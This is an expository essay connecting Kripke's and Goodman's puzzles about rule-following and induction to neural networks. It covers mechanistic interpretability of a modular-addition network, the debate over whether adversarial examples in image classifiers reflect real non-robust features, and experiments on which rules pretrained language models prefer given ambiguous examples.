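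Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by comparing people with fragile glasses. A glass is disposed to break if struck on a distant star, even though it would decay long before getting there. Similarly, a person's disposition to add could extend to numbers too large for them to handle. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass on the star would still be the same kind of object, while a person who could handle such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. We could learn nothing about an actual human's dispositions from what that being would say.

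Jared Warren tried to answer the second objection by counting only a person's stable dispositions in normal situations, such as when the person is sober and alert. But according to the encyclopedia entry, someone could be sober and alert, mean a quus-like function, and give the sum by mistake. To exclude this case, the definition of a normal situation would apparently have to mention that the person means addition, which is the fact the dispositions were supposed to explain.

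### How far a mechanism answers Kripke

Kripke's finitude objection does not apply to the function that the modulo-113 network computes, because there are only 12,769 possible inputs and a researcher can run them all. For 68 and 57, the network outputs 12, the remainder when 125 is divided by 113, whereas quus would give 5. Running every input rules out quus and every other rival that differs from addition modulo 113 on any of these inputs, without any study of the weights. It doesn't show that the network computes ordinary addition, which covers infinitely many numbers, whereas the network has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112.

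The finitude problem returns with networks that accept longer inputs. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which uses quus to introduce the problem of extending a function consistently, notes that a network trained on lists of up to 20 items can be expected to fail at 20,000 items or sooner. If a network added long numbers by repeating one step for each digit, inspecting the mechanism could show that nothing in the step changes at the 57th digit. But a real network has limited memory and precision, so at some length it would fail. The claim that it would have continued to add describes an idealized network, and Boghossian's reply to Blackburn applies to it too.

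A mechanism can also help explain errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles of their Pizza network, it answered 91.4% of the pairs correctly. We could call it an adder that makes mistakes or a network that computes some other function perfectly. The Pizza algorithm explains the errors, which should occur where the midpoint lies close to the centre, much as forgetting to carry explains a pupil's wrong sum. This is a good reason to call the network a damaged adder, but doing so assumes that it was meant to add. Kripke made this objection to the idea that a machine could embody a person's meaning. Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, which its parts alone do not determine.

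The weights also contain no standard for what the network ought to answer. The labels supplied one during training. In Kripke's own solution, people get theirs from a community's practice of correcting its members. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that a speaker remains subject to correction, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases.

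Inspecting a network's mechanism can therefore show which procedure the network uses and why it gives the answers it does. This is a substantial answer to the attribution question of which function or rule a network embodies, although it does not establish that the answers are correct. It determines what the network's symbols mean only if meaning requires nothing beyond the procedure and the way it produces those answers. An engineer asking the attribution question can judge correctness by a standard that does not come from the network.

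### Does "adding" already choose a description?

The network receives 113 symbols with no built-in order or size. If the researchers had swapped the symbols for 5 and 90 throughout the table, training would have been just as likely to succeed, and the network would have placed each symbol in the other's position. Someone could describe the result either as addition with two mislabeled symbols or as an unfamiliar operation on ordinary numbers. The ambiguity is harmless because both descriptions predict the same output symbol for every input.

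Investigators also choose the mathematical terms in which they look for a rule, and this choice matters more. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines transformers that learned multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier analyses described their workings using the waves that suit addition, and found a dense mixture of many frequencies, compared with five in the adding network. With the corresponding waves for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the algorithm becomes readable. The networks multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

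The same weights have a complicated description in one language and a simple one in the other, as with f₂ in the y and z codes. An investigator who had only the first kind of wave might have concluded that the network followed no simple rule. Mathematicians have long used both kinds, and in this sense entrenched vocabulary affects which rules people find, but not what the network computes. An accurate description in either language gives the same predictions.

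Even the number of algorithms depends on the level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarizes the difference as Clock adding angles and Pizza adding vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Repairing a network requires the finer description, but the coarser one is enough to understand what networks of this kind have in common.

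The philosopher David Lewis thought that some descriptions are better than others because of how the world is. In his view, adding is more natural than quadding, since quadding requires doing something different when the numbers get large. He also thought that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently. In a network, one can look for a part that does this. A network that computed quus would need some part that responds to whether an input has reached 57, much as the emerald network's twin had a unit that responded to the date.

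But whether a network is "doing something different" for some inputs also depends on how we describe it. Every ReLU unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the absolute value in the Pizza algorithm is z when z is positive and −z when z is negative. The algorithm treats all inputs alike only if we count taking an absolute value as a single operation. Boghossian raised a similar doubt about Lewis's proposal, because he saw no obvious notion of naturalness that would apply to both mathematical functions and physical properties.

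Goodman would probably have said that entrenchment must decide which words count as basic. Dorst's objection to entrenchment applies here too, since past uses of "multiply", like those of "green", also fit an odd meaning. Goodman could rely instead on each speaker's own record, assuming that speakers at least know what they themselves have meant. Dorst replies that if the class of green things and the class of grue things differ only in their history of use, nothing makes it true that a speaker was using one class and not the other. Their histories can differ only if the classes already differ in some other way. Dorst therefore regards Goodman's riddle as a special case of Kripke's paradox, and thinks Goodman could not simply assume that the paradox has a solution.

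This argument casts doubt on an inspector's report more than on the network itself. A sceptic can ask whether "multiply" in the report means *quultiply*, but running the network does not require interpreting the report or the weights. A network with a quus-like part would light up a different symbol for 68 and 57 whatever anyone meant by "multiply", and Dorst finds this kind of physical difference missing from Goodman's account of predicates. Which function a network computes therefore does not depend on entrenchment. Entrenchment may be needed to explain how people's descriptions get their meaning, but that problem affects descriptions of emeralds just as much. Dorst also leaves open whether we should accept the assumptions from which Goodman derives the paradox.

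### Predicting answers from internal patterns

When researchers cannot run every input, two accounts of a mechanism can fit all the evidence and still make different predictions about new cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a network might represent gender directly or use a person's profession as a substitute for it. Both accounts can be reproducible, so deciding between them requires comparing their predictions for out-of-distribution inputs.

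Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025 on the bracket networks described earlier, and found that certain attention heads predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule. A head counted if it picked out the places with too many closing brackets on at least 80% of the relevant ordinary strings. Similarly, among 79 transformers that formed English questions, those with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary in ordinary sentences usually followed the hierarchical rule on sentences where the rules diverged.

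Some of the heads in the bracket networks worked against the rule they predicted, and switching off the heads in the question networks made almost no difference. When Li and colleagues replaced all the attention patterns in the bracket networks with uniform attention, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and this effect poorly predicted the effect on diverging strings. A researcher who tested a part of the network only on ordinary inputs could therefore wrongly conclude that the part did not matter.

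About a quarter of the heads of the most common type also attended consistently to the places with too many closing brackets on diverging strings, which they had not done consistently on ordinary strings. A description of such a head that is accurate on ordinary strings can therefore fail on diverging ones, just as a generalization about examined emeralds can fail on later ones. Li and colleagues could still make predictions because they had trained hundreds of networks and knew how the earlier ones had turned out. Their method projects a regularity from some networks to others, so it relies on induction in a way that running all 12,769 sums does not.

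Researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of the mechanisms in large language models. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a one-layer network, and larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

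## Adversarial examples: features that networks project and people do not see

Nanda and colleagues could describe their adding network in existing mathematical terms, but image classifiers also rely on patterns that people cannot see and have no words for. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers had changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers can find such a change by computing the gradient for the pixels instead of the weights, then moving each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score of a wrong class.

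Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of these numbers, with each weight either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each number by 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by only about 0.02.

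Many adversarial examples made to fool one network also fooled networks with other architectures and training sets, and those networks often gave the same wrong label. Researchers had first expected each example to exploit a quirk of one network.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the altered pixels carry real information about the classes. It defines a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. For example, if the average is 0.3 and the attacker can shift f by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case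 average is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust.

To separate the two kinds of feature, they started with a network trained by *adversarial training*, in which each step finds the worst permitted change to an image and trains the network on the result. This discourages reliance on non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way, and gave it the original's label. In the new training set, the features that the adversarially trained network used still predicted the label, while other features had almost no connection to it. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way was accurate and resisted small perturbations. When they used an ordinary network to guide the alterations, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to such perturbations.

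In another experiment, they altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that, for instance, every cat was labelled "deer". They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

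| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed rule puts two cues in conflict, as with the stacked digits and vehicles. A network that learned the visible shapes would label ordinary photographs of cats "deer" and get nearly everything wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, which contained features that are also present in ordinary photographs of deer but that people do not see.

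This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. If independently trained networks learn the same fragile features, a change to those features will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with fixed-rule labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

### What the replies granted and disputed

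The online journal Distill published six comments on this work, with responses. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments, with no failed attempts. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first.

Goh found a flaw in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but an attack that pushes each image towards its new label also moves the feature slightly towards that label's value. This restores a faint correlation that a new network could learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set. After training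 on the fixed-rule set it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so such faint correlations can't explain the 43.7%.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different seeds, still answered correctly. The table compares these with ordinary adversarial examples, with each number in the image changed by at most 8/255. All new labels followed a fixed rule.

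| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images: label that fits the visible shape | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Even with the ordinary attack, the new network followed the visible shape more often than the perturbation. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each number, the order reversed, and 33.2% of the network's labels were correct while 27.3% fitted the shape. The cue a network learned therefore depended on how the attacker could spread the change over the image.

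Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature, with an argument much like Goodman's. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the images the source produces. One can construct it by reversing the robust feature on slightly altered images, just as the emerald network's twin reverses its answer after T. Under the definition, then, every collection of images has useful non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a collection from the fact that it has them.

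Ilyas and colleagues had already admitted that their definition lets in some contrived features. Their experiment gives better reason to think that the networks use other features, because an attack on a contrived feature of this kind would change only the contrived part, and the altered cats would teach a new network nothing about ordinary deer. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, and say they never meant to deny it. They also accept that the data may not be the only cause, since perhaps only certain architectures can learn the fragile features. But they maintain that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

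### How far the features transfer

Later experiments support a mixture of the two explanations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on apparently mislabelled CIFAR-10 images and reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with labels assigned by a fixed rule. When they used perturbations chosen not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. They also measured how much each successful attack on one network affected four others trained from different seeds. When each pixel value could change by at most 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks had hardly any effect on the other networks. At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. This suggests that small attacks often exploited quirks of one network, while larger ones nearly always changed features that the networks shared.

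Those networks had all learned from images with class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also tested three methods that learn without labels, by matching different crops of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the classes from each network's internal representations. For each method, they divided the accuracy after training on robust or non-robust features alone by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. Across all four methods, including learning from labels, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures that had learned from labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust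 features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

More recent results show that both architecture and training affect transfer. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations made for one ResNet transferred much better to other ResNets than to other architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made with ordinary ones, including between designs as different as convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial training makes different architectures sensitive to the same regions of an image. Networks can therefore agree because they were trained in the same way.

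Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if only a few are present at a time, because each feature can have its own direction that overlaps slightly with the others. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, whose overlaps add up to a strong false signal for another feature. In small artificial networks, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. For a real image network, they had only indirect evidence that adversarial training had the same effect. They suggest that training on apparently mislabelled images works because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features. If so, the network determines how features from the data are combined into a noise-like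 pattern.

A network's classes differ enormously from human ones. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a given class with at least 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of a single class varied in only about 10 to 20. Many of the images that the network classified as cats with high confidence looked like noise to people. In a test of 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, but the classes of even the most robust networks remained far from human ones. The network's "cat" class matches the human one on nearly all photographs of cats but differs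 from it on a vast number of images that no camera would produce.

### Buckner's argument

Buckner connects these findings to Goodman's riddle and to the charge that entrenchment is an accident of history. In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", the American philosopher W. V. Quine answered the charge by appealing to evolution. Green things look alike to us, and grue things do not, because noticing that green things are similar helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. We therefore have some reason to trust the predicates that strike us as natural, though later evidence could defeat that reason.

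Quine here explains entrenchment by an inborn sense of which things are of a kind. Goodman had considered the reverse, suggesting that the entrenchment of classes might distinguish "genuine" kinds from merely "artificial" ones (quoted in Mueller 1995, *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates*). On that view, there are no grounds for calling a class genuine if nobody has ever projected it.

Buckner then points out that Quine's reason for preferring our predicates is practical. They have worked, but that doesn't show that predicates we cannot perceive would work less well. Ilyas and colleagues seem to have found such predicates in their experiments. Evolution never equipped us to notice them, but networks project them, and they predict the labels of new photographs. Anyone who accepts "green" because of its success therefore has a reason to accept these too. Quine himself expected mature sciences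 to replace our inborn sense of similarity with the classes their best theories required.

Protein folding shows why this could matter. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and experts struggled for decades to predict the shape from the chain. The network AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered the field's main competition. Buckner speculates that it may have used "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread over the entire chain that people cannot grasp. Boge (2024) reports in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that in 2020 AlphaFold's successor predicted the shape to within experimental accuracy in about two thirds of the test cases. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Boge discusses the opposite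 case, in which a network succeeds by using features that generalize but for which humans have no concept.

### Real features and artefacts

Buckner argues that a pattern that is not noise may still be an *artefact*, which is useful for prediction but owes its form partly to the method of observation or analysis, and so doesn't conclude that science should adopt every feature that helps a network predict. Lens flares in a photograph, for example, carry information about the position and brightness of light sources, but their shape depends on the lens, and nobody at the scene would have seen them. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. In Buckner's experience, the aura predicted that forest perfectly, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

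The *Gibbs phenomenon* is a mathematical example. Suppose we approximate a signal that jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0 by adding n smooth waves:

S(x) = (4/π)(sin x + sin 3x/3 + … + sin((2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)).

Just after the jump, the sum overshoots. Its first peak is at x = π/(2n), so adding waves moves it closer to the jump, but its height approaches about 1.18 instead of 1. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, and anyone who knows its cause can use it for that without mistaking the peak's height for the signal's.

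Other features are real even though people do not perceive them. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display succeeds, so they are not artefacts just because most humans cannot see them. The non-robust features in photographs could be real, like the plumage contrasts, or artefacts, like the lens flare. Both kinds can be useful for prediction, so usefulness alone does not show which they are.

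The distinction also depends on what people want to know. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately put lens flares into a *Star Trek* film. Someone studying the film's style would treat them as part of the scene, but a viewer following the story would be wrong to take one for a phaser beam.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real features. The first is to classify the features and find out which design choices produce them. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh had already distinguished two kinds of useful feature. Some are fragile only because something useless is mixed in, and others are collections of weak features that are useful together. Researchers have also traced one artefact, the checkerboard patterns in some generated images, to the step size of a particular operation. The second way is *triangulation*, which means asking the same question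 by methods with different weaknesses and trusting the answers they share. The third is intervention. Medicine can remove a migraine aura from a person's view of a forest without changing the forest. If altering an interaction fingerprint changed a protein's folding as predicted, this would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is real.

The results on transfer amount to a first attempt at triangulation, and non-robust features did badly in it. But a method can miss a real feature because of its design. For example, training a network to match different crops of a picture teaches it to ignore whatever changes from crop to crop, including any real information. The intervention test is harder to apply to photographs. An adversarial perturbation changes a feature of the image without changing the animal, but this doesn't show that the feature is unreal, because painting over the ears in the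 photograph does the same and ears are real. The test would require changing the animal and checking whether the feature changed with it. Biologists can do this with proteins by replacing an amino acid and measuring the new shape.

### Does success on new photographs make a predicate projectible?

Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new photographs from the same collections as the training photographs. This is like examining more emeralds before T: the source has not yet changed, so the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". The experiments therefore show that networks project non-robust features successfully within one source, but not that these features are projectible in the sense that separates green from grue.

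The networks learned from altered images and correctly classified many unaltered ones, so they did face one change between training and testing. However, the network that guided the alterations had learned from ordinary photographs in the same collection, so the useful features and the test images came from the same source. In a comment for Distill, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks treated non-robust features as a special case of superficial correlations, which hold in one collection of data and may disappear in the next.

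Adversarial examples are themselves a change in the source of the data, and the features fail on them. Buckner hesitates to call the network's answer an error, because these images are usually artificial and there may be no fact about what they show. That seems right for patterns built up from noise, but the altered panda image began as a photograph of a panda, and the people who labelled the images decided what counts as one. Protein shapes are a much better case for Buckner's argument than photographs, because measurement can show whether the network or the expert is right.

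Agreement among networks is weaker evidence than it might seem, because networks with different architectures often share a training set, labels and a learning method, and all of them are trained by following gradients. If a shared bias leads them all to the same fragile pattern, their agreement is evidence about the bias. The weak transfer of adversarial examples between learning methods suggests that some of the agreement comes from such a bias, as does the finding that adversarial training increases agreement.

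### The same objections to human predicates

A defender of the networks can reply that human predicates face the same problem. Our sense of similarity evolved in the environments where our ancestors lived, and its success there does not show that it will succeed elsewhere. Buckner notes that there is little reason to expect evolved minds to be suited to quantum physics or protein folding. The grue problem applies to evolution too, since natural selection before T could not have favoured creatures that expected green emeralds over creatures that expected grue ones. Quine can explain why the entrenchment of "green" was not an accident, but his explanation relies on biology, which people learned by induction.

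Human agreement may also come from a shared bias. People agree that a bird's plumage is plain because they have similar eyes. People can share some of the networks' mistakes, too. Buckner cites one experiment in which altered images misled people who had little time to look, and another in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, which labels networks had given to nonsense images.

Both objections therefore apply to people and networks alike, and neither shows that the two records are equally good. People have applied "green" in many kinds of light to things they could also touch, cut open and analyse, and have connected it to wavelengths that instruments measure. They have also given up classes that misled them, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. The non-robust features of CIFAR-10 have a record of success on one collection of photographs, mostly with a single way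 of learning. A network's predicates could acquire a more varied record. Where measurements can check the predictions, as with proteins, people could test the features without perceiving them.

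## Pretrained language models given ambiguous examples: past training as entrenchment

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, so they had no earlier projections to draw on when they were given examples that fit two rules. Pretrained language models have already made billions of projections during *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict hidden or upcoming words in a large body of text. That text contains "green" very often and "grue" hardly ever, and it applies "green" to things nobody had seen yet, as in "the leaves will be green by May". If any networks have something like entrenched predicates, pretrained language models should.

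### From surface features to grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied the effect of pretraining on RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT. They fine-tuned it to sort sentences into two classes that a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted perfectly. One grammatical feature was whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form. The other three concerned irregular past-tense verbs, adjectives, and the structural difference between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep". The five surface features were whether the sentence contains "the", whether it begins with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", how long the sentence is, and whether its words start with capital letters. Pairing each grammatical feature with each surface feature gave 20 tasks.

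A program generated the sentences, so many of them are odd. These come from the task that pairs the "-ing" form with the word "the":

| Used in | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
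| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on four amounts of text from Wikipedia and online books, with three models for each amount. They also included the public version, RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. In some versions of each task, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences were counterexamples to the surface rule. The table shows which rule the models tended to follow, and how many counterexamples it took before they began to favor the grammatical rule.

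| Words of pretraining | With no counterexamples | Grammatical rule begins to win at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 100 million | surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | often grammatical, but still often surface | already under way at 0% |

The smaller models followed the surface rule even when they could represent the grammatical feature. In separate tasks with only one feature to learn, nearly all of them learned it and applied it to new kinds of sentence. Only the features concerning adjectives and "eager to sleep" needed around 100 million words of pretraining data. Models could therefore represent most of the grammatical features long before they preferred them, so in Goodman's terms they had predicates that they did not yet project.

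The preference also varied with the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but their reliance on capital initials was hard to override. Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base usually ignored the presence of "the". Its training text also included news and web pages, so its stronger preference for grammar may not come from the amount of text alone. Among the other models, those trained on more text needed fewer counterexamples, which is better evidence that the amount matters.

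### Extractability

In concurrent work, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which feature a model would use. Their starting point was that fine-tuned BERT models tend to rely on shared words, although other researchers had shown that a simple classifier could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. They proposed that how much a model uses a feature depends on how easily the model can extract it compared with rival features, and on how much evidence the model receives against those rivals.

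Their measure of extractability is a description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of sentences that they already have. One sends the first block of labels, trains a classifier on it, and uses the classifier's predictions to shorten the code for the next block. One then retrains it on everything sent so far and continues. Each label costs as many bits as the classifier's logarithmic loss on it, and the total is the feature's *minimum description length*, or MDL. It is low if the network learns to detect the feature quickly and accurately. For a target feature t, which always determines the label, and a competing feature s, which usually accompanies it,

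relative extractability of t = MDL(s)/MDL(t).

A ratio above 1 means that the target is the easier one to extract.

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on a small recurrent network with no pretraining, which had to classify lists of ten numbers. The competing feature was always the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, the two features were about equally easy, and the network followed the target perfectly once 0.1% of the training lists were counterexamples to the competing feature. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, its MDL was about 400,000 bits, a thousand times that of the competing feature, and the network did not rely on the target even when a large share of the lists were counterexamples.

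They then fine-tuned four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) to recognize grammatical sentences. They used 20 pairs of features, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject and whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each pair they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model made almost no errors. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable, with rank correlations from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the target was easier to extract than its competitor, models relied on it even without counterexamples, when both features fitted every training sentence.

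Lovering and colleagues point out that they have not shown that extractability causes the choice. They measured extractability by training the whole network to detect one feature at a time, so the correlation is between two facts about how the same network learns. It does not explain why the network learns one feature more easily than another. Pretraining is one possible cause, but the network that classified lists of numbers had strong preferences without it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

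### Ambiguous examples in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives before answering. Its weights stay the same, so any preference for one rule over another must come from earlier training or from the prompt itself. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on prompts with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one task, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then asked for labels on texts where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words.

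The two versions differed in how they labeled pairs of sentences from MNLI, the collection used to fine-tune the 100 copies of BERT. The labels could depend on whether the first sentence implied the second, or on something else, such as whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. The older version, davinci, labeled 87.9% of the test pairs by the source of the text. The newer one, text-davinci-002, did so for 28.7% and labeled the rest by implication. OpenAI had further trained the newer version to follow instructions, and Si and colleagues suggest that this training may have included similar tasks. But the two versions also differed in their pretraining text, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

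Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the intended rule. They replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful labels such as "government" and "fiction", stated the rule in an instruction, added an explanation to every example, or replaced half the examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule instead of implication.

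| Change to the prompt | Source of the text | Length of the second sentence | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 27.3% | 39.2% |
| Meaningful labels | 95.5% | 22.8% | 36.0% |
| Instruction | 70.7% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Explanations | 76.4% | 53.8% | 42.3% |
| Half the examples replaced | 66.0% | 40.1% | 51.9% |

Labelling the classes "government" and "fiction" helped the model classify text by its source more than eight counterexamples did. Relabelling the stones also changed the emerald network's prediction, but that network had no earlier training on the words "green" or "grue". Here the labels had an effect because the model had learned from text in which people used those words. But meaningful labels didn't help with length or shared words.

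The effect of instructions also depended on earlier training. Across all the tasks in which Si and colleagues tried to steer the models towards the less standard feature, an instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of that feature by an average of 24.2 percentage points and lowered davinci's by 2.4.

### Is the preference for simple hypotheses learned?

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fitted both of two rules. One rule copied the first digit, and the other took the majority of three later digits. On new strings where the rules gave different labels, GPT-4 followed the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often.

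Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's training data, so Deora and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks they designed. In one experiment, each prompt contained lists of numbers, each paired with a weighted sum of its entries. The model had to infer the weights and compute the sum for a new list. In half of the training tasks the sum depended on every entry, and in the rest it depended only on the first half of the list. With 20 entries per list and between 10 and 19 examples, both kinds of weights can fit the examples perfectly and still give different answers for a new list. When the examples came from weights that used only half the entries, the transformers favoured those weights.

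In a second experiment, the transformers predicted the next symbol in sequences where it depended on either the last symbol or the last three. A Bayesian learner that considers both kinds equally likely beforehand gives a sequence of T symbols, drawn from an alphabet of V, a log probability of roughly

fit − (Vˢ(V − 1)/2) · log T,

where s is the number of earlier symbols that matter. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 for s = 1 and 154 for s = 3, in natural logarithms. If both hypotheses fit equally well, the simpler one is about 10⁵⁹ times as probable. Transformers trained on both kinds of sequence behaved much like this learner.

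Transformers trained only on the complex tasks did not prefer simple hypotheses. Given a sequence in which only the last symbol mattered, they still based their predictions on the last three, and the experiment with weighted sums gave a similar result. The preference for simple hypotheses therefore came from earlier training on simple tasks. The experimenters also decided what counted as simple, choosing the first half of the entries for convenience. If they had used some irregular set of combinations of the entries instead, a transformer trained on those tasks would presumably have favoured that set. This looks more like entrenchment than a general preference for simplicity.

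Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested models on a harder task, stating the simplest set of hypotheses that explains some observations. Suppose a model knows that rats and squirrels are rodents, and observes that several of each are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains everything, but so do "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together. An answer's score is the average number of times each of its hypotheses helps explain an observation, divided by the same average for the best answer. In one example, the best answer has three hypotheses, each used three times. An answer with five hypotheses, used ten times in all, averages 2, so it scores 2/3, or about 0.67.

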